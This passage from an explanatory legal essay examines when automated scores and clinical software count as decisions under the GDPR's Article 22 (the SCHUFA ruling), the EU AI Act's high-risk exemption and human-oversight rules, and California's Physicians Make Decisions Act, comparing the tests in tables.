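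A company that sells scores can fall under this rule even if somebody else makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

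The court found that all three conditions were met. It held that "decision" is a broad term that can include a calculated probability. The scoring was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a person. The score affected her significantly, because banks refused consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The court concluded that when a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the decision.

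The court's other reason was that a narrower reading would let the agency avoid the safeguards that Article 22 is meant to provide. If the score were treated as mere preparation for the bank's decision, the agency would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain a method it had never seen, so applicants could not get an explanation from either.

The same logic could apply to a clinical risk score. Suppose an outside company estimates each outpatient's chance of a clot, and a hospital normally scans only patients whose estimate is above 10%. Doctors scan nine of the 900 patients below that threshold, so a low score leads to no scan in 99% of cases, which is similar to how the banks behaved. If going without a scan significantly affects a patient, the company may have made an automated decision about all 900 patients, even though a doctor saw each of them.

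But a figure of 99% can be misleading in medicine, because most patients don't need most tests. If doctors at the same hospital scanned 90 of every 900 similar patients before they had the score, they already refused scans to 90% of them. The score would then have changed the result for about 81 patients, or 9%. If the doctors used to scan 450, it would have changed the result for about 441. The court did not have to make this comparison, because the German court had already found that the score was normally decisive. A court considering a hospital's score would have good reason to ask for the comparison.

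It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to a hospital that runs its own model. The court stressed that three parties were involved, whereas a hospital that both calculates and uses the score can be asked to explain it. Any dispute would then probably be about whether the doctor's involvement was real enough that the decision was not solely automated.

When a system's output counts as a decision, the rules are stricter in medicine than in lending. An automated decision based on health data requires suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A separate GDPR provision lets hospitals use health data to provide care, but it is not a valid basis for automated decisions under Article 22. The court interpreted the original wording of Article 22, which the European Commission proposed to revise in November 2025.

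### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside body's safety assessment, or systems for a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage and decisions on public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts some systems, but only in the second group. The exemption therefore doesn't apply to most software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment, because European device law generally requires an outside assessment of such software.

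The exemption still helps explain what the law means by a decision. A system on the list of uses can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, does not materially influence the outcome, and meets at least one of four conditions, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises. In the examples here, the breathless man later applies to a public authority for home oxygen equipment.

| Condition | Possible example |
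|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Files his letters and finds duplicates |
| Improves work that a person has already completed | Corrects the language of the official's finished assessment |
| Detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment | Points out that the official's finished decision departs from her usual practice |
| Prepares for an assessment | Converts his medical records into searchable text |

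A score for how badly he needs the oxygen would not qualify for the exemption, which is never available to a system that profiles people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to analyse or predict someone's health. A system that produces a score evaluating an individual therefore remains high-risk, even though its developer may regard the score as preparation for a human decision.

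Dividing the software into parts doesn't exempt it either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats connected components as one system if their combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A program that extracts the man's oxygen readings might be exempt on its own, but not if it feeds them to another program that scores his application.

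The guidelines also contain no "human-in-the-loop exemption", as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) puts it. A provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring someone to approve the output, though the amount of human involvement can help to show that a task is merely preparatory. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, a briefing for businesses, adds that the guidelines take account of systematic reliance on AI output even where a person formally decides. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

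The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. In the United States, by contrast, software may be exempt from device regulation if a clinician can review its recommendations.

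Article 14 mostly secures formal discretion. It doesn't require a hospital to measure how often its clinicians change an outcome, although the word "effectively" gives regulators some room to ask about this. It also doesn't require a person to approve each case. A drug order that goes through after a countdown might satisfy it if the clinician had enough time to notice and stop the order.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the text of Article 6(3) or Article 14. Providers that rely on the exemption must still document their reasons and register the system, though with less paperwork.

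Medical devices may eventually follow somewhat different oversight rules, because the amendment lets the Commission limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies.

### Decisions reserved for a clinician

Some laws specify who must decide rather than what form the software's output may take. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that determination.

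The Act also requires this person to consider the recommendation of the clinician who requested the care and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software could therefore extract findings, compare a request with a guideline or estimate how likely the request is to meet the criteria. If the estimate is low, the insurer still needs a professional to judge the case before it refuses to pay.

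The ban covers denials, delays and changes, the outcomes that can leave a patient without treatment. Automatic approvals are less likely to cause harm, and requiring a physician for every approval could slow down care. But another sentence of the Act, read literally, reserves every determination of medical necessity for a professional, so it is not completely clear whether the Act allows automatic approvals.

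How well a rule of this kind protects patients depends on how carefully the physician reviews each case before signing. A physician who signs 300 denials in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a long medical history. Because the Act requires her to make the determination and not just sign it, a patient would have grounds to argue that she had not really made it. The patient would still have to find out how long she spent on the case.

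### Comparing the tests

The FDA regulates products, Article 22 protects the people whom decisions affect, and the California Act controls insurers. Classifying software as a device or as high-risk does not mean that it has made a decision. But each law has to separate help from something closer to a decision, and each does so differently. American billing codes draw the line elsewhere, at a stated conclusion.

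| Test | Outputs on the decision side | How a design could pass without leaving a real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options (FDA, 2022) | A single diagnosis, a risk score or a draft treatment plan | Add an option that nobody should choose |
| Only one appropriate option (FDA, 2026) | A single answer when reasonable alternatives exist | Rule out the alternatives too readily |
| Ability to review the basis (FDA) | Any output with a hidden basis, even a list | Supply an explanation that nobody reads |
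| Time (FDA) | Any output for an urgent decision | Allow enough time on paper but not on a busy ward |
| Actual influence (SCHUFA) | Any output that nearly always settles the result, most obviously a score | Override some cases at random |
| Intended task (AI Act, Article 6(3)) | A score that evaluates a person, but not filing or simple preparation | Describe an influential output as preparation |
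| Who decides (California) | A denial that no qualified professional has judged | Have a professional sign without thinking |

If a clinician must choose from a shortlist, it can offer several options and still exclude the right diagnosis, so the number of options is a weak measure of how much choice the clinician has. One could argue that such a list directs the clinician's judgement under the FDA's guidance, because the agency's examples are lists for a professional to consider.

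Under most of these tests, extracted findings count as support if the clinician can check them against the source and has time to do so. Under the SCHUFA test, they could still count as a decision. If software selects three facts from a long record and an official bases nearly every refusal on those facts alone, the selection may play the same role as a low credit score. No court has extended the judgment that far, and a list of facts is less obviously a "decision" than a probability is.

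The actual influence test comes closest to measuring exercised discretion, but it has the same weakness as the override rate. The bail judges could easily show that the software had not decided for them, even though most of their overrides made matters worse. A doctor who carefully examines every patient and nearly always agrees with an accurate score could look like the banks that relied on SCHUFA.

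A test of influence also makes a tool's legal status depend on how people behave after it is sold. If a European hospital coached and ranked its doctors, as the Nairobi clinics did, to make them follow an outside company's risk score, the score could become an automated decision without any change to the software. The company might then be breaking the law because of a hospital policy it didn't know about.
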